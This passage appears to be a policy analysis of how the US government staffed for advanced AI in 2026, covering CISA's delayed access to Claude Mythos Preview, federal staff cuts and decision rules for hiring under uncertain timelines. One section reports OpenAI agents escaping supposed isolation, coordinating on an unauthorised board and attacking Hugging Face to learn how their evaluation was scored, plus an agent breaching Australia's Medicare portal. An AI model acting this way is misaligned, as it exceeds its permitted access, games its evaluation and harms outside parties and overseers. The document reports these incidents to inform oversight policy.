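In the week of 6 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic said the model could do this in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave more than 40 organisations access, rather than putting the model on sale, so they could repair their own systems before criminals or hostile governments had anything similar.

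The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a much larger CAISI, describes what followed as a failure to prepare. By its account, the government had more than a year's warning that models were approaching this level. The government still had to hastily set up an interagency task force and call bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks, power plants and water systems, had no access to the model for weeks.

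News reports confirm most of this. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) describes a short-notice meeting at the Treasury on 7 April, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and other large banks about Mythos. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television but said the bankers were already in town. Either way, the meeting is weak evidence of poor preparation, because a well-prepared government might also have called in the banks. The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting that week, and the Bank of England was planning one even though Britain had been running a testing institute since 2023.

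Details about the task force are less clear. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) describes calls with technology executives in an effort led by National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose White House office coordinates cyber policy.

IFP's best-supported claim is about CISA. Two weeks after the announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA had no access to the model, although the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it and CAISI was reportedly testing it. CISA got full access only around 10 June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

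| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Bessent and Powell warn bank chiefs |
| 21 April | CISA still has no access to Mythos |
| Early May | The White House floats the idea of vetting models before release, then drops it |
| 21 May | President Trump postpones an executive order on AI and cybersecurity hours before he is due to sign it |
| 2 June | Trump signs an order |
| About 10 June | CISA gets full access |
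| 6 July | Reuters reports that CISA is using Mythos to check government software |
| Mid-July | The White House announces a group through which AI developers and essential services share information about software flaws |

CISA therefore got the model nine weeks after the announcement. By early July a CISA team was using it to scan government code and had already found a large number of flaws, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*. Reuters could not establish how serious the flaws were. With access in April, the team could presumably have started finding them two months earlier. None of these reports connects an attack to the delay, so the documented harm is lost time, and how much that time mattered depends on flaws that nobody has described in public.

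A shortage of staff may not have caused the delay. Anthropic chose who received the model, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Anthropic had also briefed CISA on the model, so the agency knew what it was missing. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 and never replaced its chief AI officer, who left that year. CISA may therefore have had nobody whose job was to ask for the model, but Axios reported in April that it was unclear whether the turmoil at the agency had played any part.

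Even when CISA finally got the model, Cairncross's office had not said how the agency should use it. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that technology leaders at other agencies complained of the same thing. A shortage of experts probably did the most harm here. POLITICO's *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross is leading the effort* (2026) reports that his office had about three dozen people, compared with nearly 100 under President Biden, and that only a few of them worked on policy. Among other questions, the office asked companies what the government's most effective role would be.

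These figures come from anonymous officials, some of whom wanted Cairncross to move faster. The White House defended his work. Frazier (2026) reports in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* that the office has 85 employees, the number in the President's budget. Both figures could be right if many posts were vacant. Frazier also notes that some security experts thought the alarm about Mythos was premature. According to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026), Trump removed Cairncross in November, saying he "didn't think that person was good enough".

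More experts could have improved some of the decisions that spring, but not others. POLITICO's sources say that other agencies rejected the first draft of the executive order because parts of it were legally doubtful or impractical. Lawyers and engineers who knew the subject could have caught those problems. Bailey (2026), in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready*, describes how the White House suggested vetting AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration vets medicines, then retreated within 48 hours. In-house experts might have worked out what such vetting would involve before the White House suggested it.

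Even a hundred more evaluators could have done little about the order's postponement on 21 May, because they would not have settled who was in charge. Frazier reports that Trump postponed it after a call from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and that neither Cairncross nor Bessent knew in advance. Bessent and Cairncross were also quarrelling over how fast to act, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026).

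Parts of the system worked. The NSA had the model in April, and CAISI was apparently testing it, because both had staff who could use it and contacts at the company. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements in early May to have their models tested. They signed with a small team that already existed, and creating such a team takes much longer than signing an agreement.

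### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of its own AI agents when many of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated, were exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

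Government testers would probably not have prevented the break-in, which happened during a company's internal test. The June executive order invites companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before release, but participation is voluntary, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Testers working under the order would have had no reason or right to monitor the company's internal test.

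Experts in government could still have helped. Before the test, they could have published a standard for isolating agents during dangerous evaluations, although OpenAI would have been free to ignore it. Afterwards, they could have checked whether the agents had reached anything else and warned other possible victims. METR did much of the investigating, but it cannot compel a company to hand over records, whereas a government investigator could if the law allowed it.

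The Australian case required different staff. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

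A team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities would have made little difference to Medicare. Security staff might have done more, either by attacking the portal with their own AI agent and fixing the flaws it found, or by noticing the intrusion in the access records. The three months of silence were mainly a legal problem. A duty to report such incidents within days would have shortened the silence even without extra staff, though someone would still have had to understand the report and act on it. The United States has a similar weakness. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that the White House's AI task force discussed in November how to get critical industries to report AI-powered attacks, while the law behind the sharing of cyber information was due to expire in December.

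### Depending on what companies say

Much of what outsiders know about such incidents comes from the companies themselves. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A government with no other source learns of a problem only when the company is ready to disclose it. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these cases, and a less open company might have said nothing.

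IFP argues that this dependence is general. Companies keep much of their knowledge about new models secret for competitive reasons, and what becomes public circulates among specialists and seldom reaches officials. Briefings for policymakers are rare, and IFP describes them as "high-level and sanitized". An official who can't run the tests can't tell whether the missing details matter. Lorrie King of the National Cyber Director's office partly conceded the point in May, saying that companies' "capabilities, ingenuity, and insight often outpace governments", as MeriTalk's *Federal Officials* reports.

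The most obvious danger to national security is that a government will miss a warning. AI companies issue many warnings, and a claim that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises the model. In-house experts can check such a claim within days of getting access. Without them, a government may dismiss a true warning as marketing or overreact to an exaggerated one.

In June the White House may have overreacted to Anthropic's release of Fable, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards against hacking. It suddenly demanded that Anthropic stop foreigners from using Fable, and the model went offline worldwide for two to three weeks. Reuters and Defense One do not explain why the government chose such a broad measure. It may have had no quick way to check whether the safeguards worked, and so could not set a narrower condition. If so, customers worldwide, including American companies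 that the rule was not aimed at, lost access because the government lacked testers.

Poor judgement of rivals' systems is harder to see from outside. IFP lists questions that it thinks the government cannot answer well, such as how far American companies are ahead of Chinese ones and whether foreign models contain hidden backdoors. The first question affected a real decision. According to Frazier, one of Sacks's arguments against the May order was that it might slow American companies down while they were only narrowly ahead of China. A 30-day review would use up a noticeable part of a lead of a few months, but very little of a two-year lead. Trump had to weigh that argument without a well-staffed team that could estimate the lead, though the intelligence agencies presumably had some view of it. IFP is asking for money for such a team, so it has a reason to stress what the government doesn't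 know.

### Too early: experts without enough to do

The direct cost of hiring too early is easy to calculate. IFP puts the full cost of a technical expert at CAISI at about $350,000 a year, including overheads. A team of 20 hired three years before anyone needs it would therefore cost $21 million, less the value of any work the team did in those years.

Some specialists could be highly valuable whatever the date of AGI. In 2026, for example, people who test models for hacking skill already have work to do. Staff are more likely to be idle in jobs that make sense only if AI becomes much more capable, such as planning for systems that run whole companies.

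A shortage of specialists may be a bigger problem than money. Few people understand both AI and computer security, and an agency that assigns them to future dangers takes them away from present ones. Nick Polk, who heads federal cybersecurity at the White House budget office, said in May that agencies should keep working on basics such as checking who is logging in, because attackers still have to get into a network before they can exploit its flaws. Travis Rosiek of the security company Rubrik argued at the same event that an organisation could now follow every rule, install every update and still be no safer. His company sells tools for recovering from attacks, and Polk's advice seems better supported, since the Medicare portal was an ordinary public system with a weakness in it.

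Expertise also goes out of date. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, expects the agency's approach to hiring to "significantly change over the next couple of years" because of AI, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Begins Hiring Push for 329 Employees*. Tests go out of date even faster. METR's time horizons have grown so quickly that a test made of half-hour tasks in late 2025 would have been little use for measuring the best model six months later. IFP assumes that many of CAISI's tests could run for years without major updates, which looks optimistic. Evaluators' skills lose less of their value, because someone who has spent two years testing weaker models has also learned how models cheat and how tests go wrong.

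An early forecast can also lead to early rules, and heavy rules tend to favour large firms. Suppose every new model needed a government review that cost its developer $10 million (an invented figure). One review would take 0.1% of annual revenue from a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% from one that earns $50 million. The large company might even welcome the rule. This harm is still hypothetical in the United States, since the June order forbids mandatory licensing. It would also come from the rule rather than from the experts, who might have advised against it.

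The 1976 swine flu campaign is the best-known American case of preparing for a disaster that never came. After an outbreak at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, killed one soldier, experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. President Ford proposed vaccinating the whole population, and Congress voted $135 million, nearly $800 million in today's money. More than 40 million people received the vaccine between October and December. Officials then stopped the campaign because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. Later studies put the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations. The head of the government's disease control agency lost his job.

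Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg examined the decision for the health department and published their findings as *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). One of their main criticisms was that officials had decided more than they needed to at the time. The government could have made and stored the vaccine, then waited to see whether the virus spread before committing to mass vaccination, but it committed to both at once. Similarly, a government that acts on an early forecast of advanced AI can hire testers, which is more like making the vaccine, without requiring every company to get a licence, which is more like injecting 40 million people. If the forecast is wrong, it will have made a much smaller mistake.

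A wrong forecast can damage officials' credibility even when the preparation cost little. If they justify new posts by saying that AGI will arrive in 2027, and it still hasn't by 2029, they may struggle to get funding then, even for dangers that have become real.

### Cutting staff before AI can replace them

In 2025 the US government reduced its workforce faster than it had in decades. Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, said in November that about 317,000 employees had left during the year and about 68,000 had joined, a net loss of about 249,000. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) gives a similar figure of roughly 250,000. DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was a federal cost-cutting initiative.

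Nobody has shown that officials made these cuts because of an AI forecast, though Brookings says DOGE presented AI as a way to become more efficient and employ fewer people. Other motives mattered at least as much. Officials objected to CISA's work on misinformation, and Trump had resented the agency since its director rejected his claims about the 2020 election. The 2025 cuts are therefore better evidence of what happens after an agency loses its experts than of why governments dismiss them.

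The administration has a serious case for a smaller workforce. A White House official told POLITICO that it was making government "more efficient to better serve the American taxpayer". Officials also said that restructuring would return CISA to its core work of defending federal networks and critical infrastructure. Some experts had doubted the agency's effectiveness even before the cuts. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports supporters' view that the cuts removed inefficiency across the government. The administration has also been hiring, and its U.S. Tech Force recruited nearly 500 engineers from private companies in less than a year. If AI does let one person do the work of two, an agency that keeps every post wastes public money.

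A State Department official estimated in October 2026 that the department's chatbot saves employees about two hours a week each. That is 5 per cent of a 40-hour week, enough to replace one employee in 20 if the department could pool all the saved time. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lost about one employee in three. The jobs at the two agencies differ, and better tools may soon save far more time, but an agency that cuts staff at CISA's rate needs a much larger productivity gain than the State Department's to make up for the loss.

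Brookings argues that the cuts slowed AI adoption, which the administration wanted to speed up. After President Biden's October 2023 order, agencies had begun recruiting AI specialists, and they projected 750 AI and related hires by September 2025. Many of the newest recruits were still on probation in February 2025, which made them easy to dismiss. The government also closed 18F, a small team that built digital services for other agencies. Staff who remained had reason to see AI as a threat to their jobs, and some may have quietly blocked trials of it.

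This account is plausible, but Brookings does not say how many AI specialists lost their jobs. About a quarter of the AI job advertisements in its data appeared in 2024 or later, so probation can explain only part of any loss. The claim that frightened employees obstructed AI projects is based on reasoning about their incentives and on interviews with technologists.

In 2025, a research and analytics group at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lost 63 employees who had worked full or part time on AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported this in March 2026, according to MeriTalk. The IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025 and planned more. It had not worked out what skills it needed or how to fill the gaps, and it agreed to write a plan.

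The figure of 63 includes part-time work, so it could represent many fewer full-time posts. The 126 uses are for the whole IRS, not just this group. GAO's second finding, that the IRS had no list of the skills it needed, is more useful to a planner. Without that list, the IRS could not have known whether it was losing 10 people too many or 60.

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a "human in the loop", meaning a person who checks what an AI system does, was "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. According to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), he would let agents work alone only with minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and a well-analysed network that keeps them away from sensitive systems. A Customs and Border Protection official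 at the same event wanted to keep people in the loop.

Rojas was giving his own view, and his safeguards are sensible, but the order of events is worrying. The department lost staff, and its official then proposed to trust AI agents because nobody was left to check them, though no test had shown that the agents were ready. His plan also depends on keeping the agents confined, and three months earlier OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had found a way to communicate and attack an outside company. A department without enough staff to check an agent's work may also fail to notice that the agent has escaped.

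CISA shows how slowly a government recovers from such cuts. About 1,000 people left in the first months of 2025, and the agency's latest reported workforce was 2,389, down from about 3,300. In June 2026 Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that he wanted to recruit about 600 people and that it would take 12 months or longer, according to MeriTalk's *Mullin*. That would restore about two-thirds of the net loss. The administration's budget proposal still called for nearly 900 further cuts.

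IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearance by September. In late November the White House lifted CISA's hiring limits and said the agency had added more than 200 people and expected to add more than 400 in the coming months. The agency was still nearly 1,000 people below its January 2025 level, according to a congressional hearing that month reported in MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. Some former employees may not want to return because officials had publicly criticised the agency and pushed people out.

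CISA has lost influence as well as staff. It was missing from public discussion of the White House's new AI task force this autumn. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA.

### How one error leads to another

Before most of these events, Lizka Vaintrob of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, described two bad outcomes for the US government in *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025). One is "state capacity collapse", in which the government becomes too weak to perform its functions while companies and other groups use AI to do more and more. Regulators cannot follow what AI companies are doing, and agencies depend on suppliers they cannot supervise.

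The other outcome is rushed adoption, in which the government uses little AI for years, then installs advanced systems everywhere at once because of a crisis or a change of priorities. Vaintrob thinks this is much more dangerous than gradual adoption. Starting early lets agencies make their mistakes with weak systems and low stakes, and train staff and write safeguards as they go. In a crisis, they have to skip some testing. The systems are also more powerful by then, so a mistake does more damage, and there may be fewer suppliers, which gives the government less power to set terms.

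Slow adoption can lead to rushed adoption in an emergency. Staff cuts make this more likely, because an agency that has lost its technologists adopts AI slowly in normal times and has nobody to check the systems it adopts in a crisis. Rushed adoption can also be hard to reverse. If a benefits agency hands its decisions to one company's system during a crisis and dismisses its caseworkers, it cannot go back to the old process when the system fails.

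Vaintrob's argument is mostly reasoning about incentives, and some of her evidence is old. In April 2025 she cited findings that job advertisements in private companies were four times as likely to concern AI as those in the public sector, but parts of the government have moved quickly since then. She imagined CISA using AI to test continuously for vulnerabilities, and by July 2026 the agency was scanning government code with Mythos. This eases her first concern but fits her second, because CISA did little with the model until after a shock and then started without clear guidance from the White House. In May the government's chief information officer was also trying to speed up the security approval that agencies need before using advanced models. Faster approval may be harmless if the old process was wasteful, and nobody has reported a failure resulting from it.

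She recommends preparing for both outcomes. If the government becomes too weak, private or foreign organisations could take over some of its functions, and safety specialists could work directly with AI companies. For a crisis, she suggests emergency teams of AI experts whom the government can borrow. She also suggests a few simple safeguards that agencies would still follow under pressure, because they would drop a long list of rules first.

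Hiring too early can also make a government respond too late the next time. If the danger doesn't appear, legislators may refuse the next staffing request, as they might have refused funding after the 1976 swine flu scare if another flu virus had emerged. The consequences of hiring too early and too late may be very unequal, so the table shows who bears them and how easily a government can recover from each error.

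| Error | Who bears the cost | How soon it shows | Can the government reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts arrive too late | People and organisations harmed by a dangerous system, and allies who rely on the government's warnings | Within days of a serious incident, though a missed warning may stay hidden | It can hire more experts after a full lead time, but some harm is permanent |
| Experts arrive too early | Taxpayers, services that lose money or specialists, and small firms if heavy rules follow | Salaries show in the first year, and lost credibility after several quiet years | Mostly, since staff can move to present problems, but rules and reputations change slowly |
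| Agencies cut existing staff too soon | People who rely on the service, and the staff who remain | Savings show at once, and errors or backlogs months or years later | Partly and slowly, as at CISA, which was still nearly 1,000 people short in November 2026 |
| Agencies adopt AI in a rush | People whose cases or data the system handles, and agencies tied to one supplier | From days to years, depending on how closely anyone checks | With difficulty once the staff who knew the old process have left |

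## Choosing a staffing level without knowing the date

Because hiring too late can do permanent harm, many people conclude that governments should plan for early arrival and accept some waste if AI comes late. Sarma and colleagues describe the usual form of this argument. If very capable AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvise. If it arrives in 2050, a government that started preparing in the 2020s will only have paid early for testers and monitoring that are useful anyway.

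The argument supports hiring somebody, but it sets no limit on how many people to hire. Sarma and colleagues object that, taken to extremes, it can justify almost any amount of spending. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and one more evaluator would reduce its probability by one in a million (both figures are invented). That evaluator would be worth $10 million, nearly 30 times the yearly cost of an expert at CAISI. The next evaluator might be worth almost as much, and so might the thousandth. A change of one in a million is too small to measure, so nobody can show that hiring the thousandth was a waste.

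The harms of over-preparing are also easy to overlook, because they are spread thinly and appear late. Nobody can count the research projects that a premature rule discouraged, whereas people will ask who was responsible if a government misses a dangerous model.

Sarma and colleagues propose funding measures that would be useful whenever advanced AI arrives, and stating which other measures depend on a date. The first group includes technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if advanced AI arrives early, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it arrives late. A staffing plan could label posts in the same way. Posts for testing AI systems' hacking skill would need no date. A post for planning how to regulate AI-run companies might be labelled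 "assumes AGI before 2032", so that budget officials would know to reconsider it if forecasts changed.

This sorting mostly concerns kinds of work, but a planner also has to decide how many people to hire. The first ten evaluators may be useful in every future, and the next hundred only if AI comes early. Sarma and colleagues also argue that security policies should assume the shorter plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared is far worse than building a testing programme too soon. That is probably right for a team costing tens of millions of dollars a year, but they give no figures, so we can't tell whether it would still be right for a team ten times the size.

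### Four decision rules

To turn an argument into a staffing level, a planner can list the options and the possible futures, estimate what each option would cost in each future, and apply a decision rule to the resulting table.

The most familiar rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. The planner gives each future a probability, multiplies it by the option's cost in that future, and adds up the results. An option that costs $100 million in a future with a 30 per cent chance, and nothing otherwise, has an expected cost of $30 million. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) summarises the rule's strong theoretical basis. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet certain reasonable-looking conditions must choose as if they had a probability for every future and were maximising expected utility. Utility measures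 how good or bad an outcome is for the person choosing, so a planner who dreads large losses can count them more heavily. The practical difficulty is supplying the probabilities.

Savage had also described, in 1951, a rule that needs no probabilities. It compares options by their regret, which here means how much more each one costs than the cheapest option in the same future, and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Anderson and Zachary explain that public bodies like the rule because their decisions can determine whether particular firms succeed or fail, and a clear-cut procedure protects officials from suspicions of favouritism. The rule is cautious, but less crudely so than choosing the option with the smallest maximum cost, because regret leaves out the part of the cost that no option could have avoided. If one future were so bad that every option cost about $10 billion,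 a planner looking only at maximum cost would choose on the basis of that future alone, even if the choice of team made almost no difference there.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes a method called robust decision making. The goal is a plan that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures and by the standards of people with different values. A computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios and searches for those in which a proposed plan does badly. People then revise the plan, and the computer searches again. Officials end up with a plan and a description of the futures in which it would fail.

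The method also uses regret, but looks for options with small regret in many futures, so a single extreme future does not determine the choice. Analysts introduce probabilities late, when few uncertainties remain, and ask how different they would have to be to change the conclusion. This helps with staffing plans because officials who could argue for months over whether the chance of AGI by 2028 is 15 or 35 per cent may find that they would choose the same team in either case.

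RAND's *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) used the method to plan the mix of munitions that the US military should hold, and found one strategy that was robust over a wide range of plausible futures. The problem resembles staffing because munitions and experts both have to be ready before anyone knows whether they will be needed. Unlike munitions, however, experts can resign when they have nothing to do or when AI developers offer them three times the salary.

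The fourth rule is to plan a sequence of steps. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) develops this approach and illustrates it with water management in the Rhine Delta. Each action has a "sell-by date", when it will no longer meet the plan's objectives. The date varies with the scenario, and a rough estimate is enough. Planners draw the possible sequences like a metro map, with transfer stations where they can switch from one action to another. They then decide what to do now and what to postpone, and name the conditions that will trigger each later step.

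In the Dutch case, existing arrangements looked adequate for about 30 years, and improvements could add about ten more. The map also shows when one choice rules out others. If the government protects the area around the IJsselmeer, a large lake, by installing bigger pumps and keeping the lake at its present level, it can no longer raise the level to store more fresh water.

A small AI testing team has a sell-by date too, perhaps when developers release dangerous models faster than it can test them. Work on building the larger team has to start a full lead time before that date. The pathways approach suits water management better than AI in one respect, because the sea rises slowly, whereas AI could pass two sell-by dates in one budget cycle. Sarma and colleagues warn that under the shortest timelines there may be too little time to observe, update and respond.

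Officials may not need to settle on a rule before they start. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) rated government response tasks against a library of AI crisis scenarios, then ranked the tasks under several rules. Most rules gave nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and joint international action near the top. The main exception was a rule that counted only tasks able to stop a crisis outright, which favoured containing a deployed system. This is encouraging but very preliminary, since a small research team had rated only 13 of 65 tasks, none more than twice. The study also ranks kinds of task, and rules that rank them the same way can still lead to different staffing levels.

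### Keeping the option to hire

A government can also pay a modest amount now so that it can act faster later, for example by keeping a reserve of experts, approving posts but leaving them vacant, or making testing agreements with developers. Lempert, Popper and Bankes mention that firms use real options analysis, which adapts methods for valuing stock options, to put a price on this kind of flexibility.

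Britain buys its electricity capacity partly in this way. It holds one auction about four years before the capacity is needed and a smaller one a year before, when it knows more about demand and which power stations will be available. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026), the grid operator recommended buying 41.4 gigawatts in the early auction for 2030–31 and 5 gigawatts in the late auction for 2027–28. The early auction may attract a wider range of suppliers. Similarly, an agency that looks for AI experts at the last minute would probably have fewer to choose from.

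The option to delay hiring is valuable only if useful information arrives while there is still time to act on it. If the first clear sign of a dangerous AI capability is a successful attack, a government that waited will have saved some salaries but learned nothing in time to help prevent it. Overstaffing is also easier to correct than understaffing. An agency can move surplus testers to other work within weeks, whereas CISA is still rebuilding after its 2025 cuts. This favours hiring slightly early, at least for staff with skills that other teams can use.

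### The lead-time rule

Suppose a team takes two years to build. If the team is needed in ten years, it makes no difference whether the government starts now or a year from now. If it is needed in 30 months, a team started today will be ready, but one started a year from now will be six months late. If it is needed in 12 months, even a team started today will be a year late.

The most important figure to get from a forecaster is therefore the probability that the need will arise before a team started today would be ready. The median date matters much less. An agency that can reconsider next year should also ask how likely the need is to arise in the third year, the first year after that team would be ready, because a team started now would meet that need in full and one started next year would not.

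For AGI and a two-year lead time, this is the 15 to 35 per cent given earlier. But the relevant date differs for each response task. A team that tests AI systems for hacking skill is already late, while one that prepares for AI-run companies may have many years.

Government planning rules can leave too little time to build a team. Mengesha and colleagues report that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. If a risk enters the assessment two years before it arrives, and a team takes two years to build, officials would have to approve the team the day the risk is added. A longer planning horizon or a shorter lead time would help. If the need is about equally likely to arise in any year, halving the lead time roughly halves the chance of being caught without a team, and it may cost less than hiring more people.

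### An illustrative example

All the figures in this example are illustrative. A government has three options:

- A small standing team costs $26 million a year. When the need appears, the government takes two years to build up the rest of what it needs.
- The same team with a reserve costs $40 million a year and leaves a gap of half a year.
- A full team costs $84 million a year and leaves no gap.

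The $26 million and $84 million come from a count of posts, explained under "Turning tasks into posts and a budget". Each year of the gap costs the country $500 million in harm that the missing staff would have prevented.

Every option includes the small team, so the calculation counts only spending above $26 million a year. The reserve adds $14 million a year and the full team adds $58 million. This spending continues until the need appears, or for 15 years if it doesn't, and the calculation treats a dollar in year 15 as equal to a dollar today. For example, if the need appears in year 2, two years of the reserve add $28 million and a half-year gap adds $250 million, for a total of $278 million.

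| Total cost in $ million | Small team | Small team and reserve | Full team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need appears in year 2 | 1,000 | 278 | 116 |
| Need appears in year 6 | 1,000 | 334 | 348 |
| No need within 15 years | 0 | 210 | 870 |
| **Largest regret** | **884** | **210** | **870** |

The small team does worst, compared with the best choice, when the need comes in year 2. It then costs $1,000 million, while the full team would have cost $116 million, a regret of $884 million. The full team does worst when 15 years pass without the need arising, because the government could have spent nothing extra. The reserve is never far from the best option and has by far the smallest maximum regret.

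Expected cost gives a more conditional answer. Suppose that only two futures are possible: the need appears in year 2, with probability p, or it does not appear within 15 years. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

- small team: 1,000p
- small team and reserve: 210 + 68p
- full team: 870 − 754p

The small team is cheapest if p is below 22.5 per cent, the reserve is cheapest if p is between 22.5 and about 80 per cent, and the full team is cheapest if p is higher. The forecast range of 15 to 35 per cent for AGI includes the lower threshold, so a planner using it could defend either the small team or the reserve.

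This comparison makes the small team look better than it is because it leaves out the possibility that the need appears in year 6, when being unprepared costs as much as in year 2. Using the AGI forecasts again as a rough guide, suppose the chances are 25 per cent for year 2, 25 per cent for year 6 and 50 per cent for no need within 15 years. The expected costs are $500 million for the small team, $258 million for the reserve and $551 million for the full team.

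A planner can test this result, as Lempert, Popper and Bankes suggest, by asking how far the probabilities would have to change before another option became cheapest. If years 2 and 6 stay equally likely, the reserve remains cheapest as long as the total chance of a need is between about 23 and 90 per cent. Most of the forecasters discussed earlier would put the chance in that range, despite their other disagreements.

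The threshold of 80 per cent for the full team is misleadingly high, because the table assumes the government pays for 15 years without reconsidering. An agency that reviews its budget every year only has to decide on the next year. One more year of the full team costs $44 million more than the reserve and saves $250 million if the need appears during that year, so it is worthwhile if the chance of that is above about 18 per cent. By the same calculation, adding a reserve to the small team is worthwhile when the yearly chance is above about 2 per cent. A chance of 15 to 35 per cent over two years is roughly 8 to 19 per cent a year, so the reserve is the better choice across nearly all that range.

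This yearly calculation could also serve as an adaptive pathway. The government would start with the reserve and move to the full team when the yearly chance of a need passes 18 per cent. It would have to use the chance for the year when the new staff would be ready, one lead time after the decision.

### Changing the assumptions

The results depend heavily on the cost of a year without enough staff and on how quickly the reserve can work, neither of which has anything to do with AI timelines. The next table uses the same two futures as the thresholds, and its last column shows the results of applying the regret rule to all three.

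| Assumptions | Small team cheapest | Reserve cheapest | Full team cheapest | Smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of gap costs $500 million and the reserve takes six months | Below 22.5% | 22.5% to 80% | Above 80% | Reserve |
| A year of gap costs $2 billion | Below 7% | 7% to 42% | Above 42% | Full team, narrowly |
| The reserve takes 18 months | Below 48.6% | 48.6% to 49.9% | Above 49.9% | Reserve |

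If each year of the staffing gap costs $2 billion, the small team is cheapest only when an early need is very unlikely, and the full team is cheapest when the probability of an early need is above about 42 per cent. The reserve is cheapest in between, so anyone who accepts the forecast of 15 to 35 per cent should choose it, wherever in that range they think the probability lies.

If the reserve takes 18 months to start work, it is cheapest only in a narrow range of probabilities near 49 per cent. At almost any other probability, the government should choose either the small team or the full one. With both changes, the small team is cheapest below about 18 per cent and the full team above it, leaving almost no range in which the reserve is cheapest.

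The size of the loss and how quickly reserve staff can start can matter as much as when advanced AI arrives. A planner may learn more from a practice call-up than from another forecast. Six months is an optimistic estimate for bringing in reserve staff unless the government has cleared and contracted them in advance, which is a recruitment problem.

The slow reserve also shows that the rules can disagree sharply. It still has the smallest maximum regret, at $662 million, although there is almost no probability at which it has the lowest expected cost. The regret rule tends to result in compromises, including rather bad ones. Anderson and Zachary give an example in which the rule leads to an option that no set of probabilities could justify.

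### Weak points in the method

The loss figure of $500 million is a guess, and nobody has a good way to improve it. There is no public estimate even of the harm from CISA's wait for Claude Mythos Preview. The figure should include only harm that more staff would have prevented. If an agency lacks legal powers, or if its leaders are quarrelling, a full team may prevent little more harm than a small one.

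Officials who can only guess at the harm from a staffing gap can calculate how large it would have to be to justify the reserve. With a 25 per cent chance of a need in year 2 and no need otherwise, the reserve is worth having if a year-long gap would cost more than about $440 million. Officials may find it easier to judge whether the harm would exceed that amount than to estimate it.

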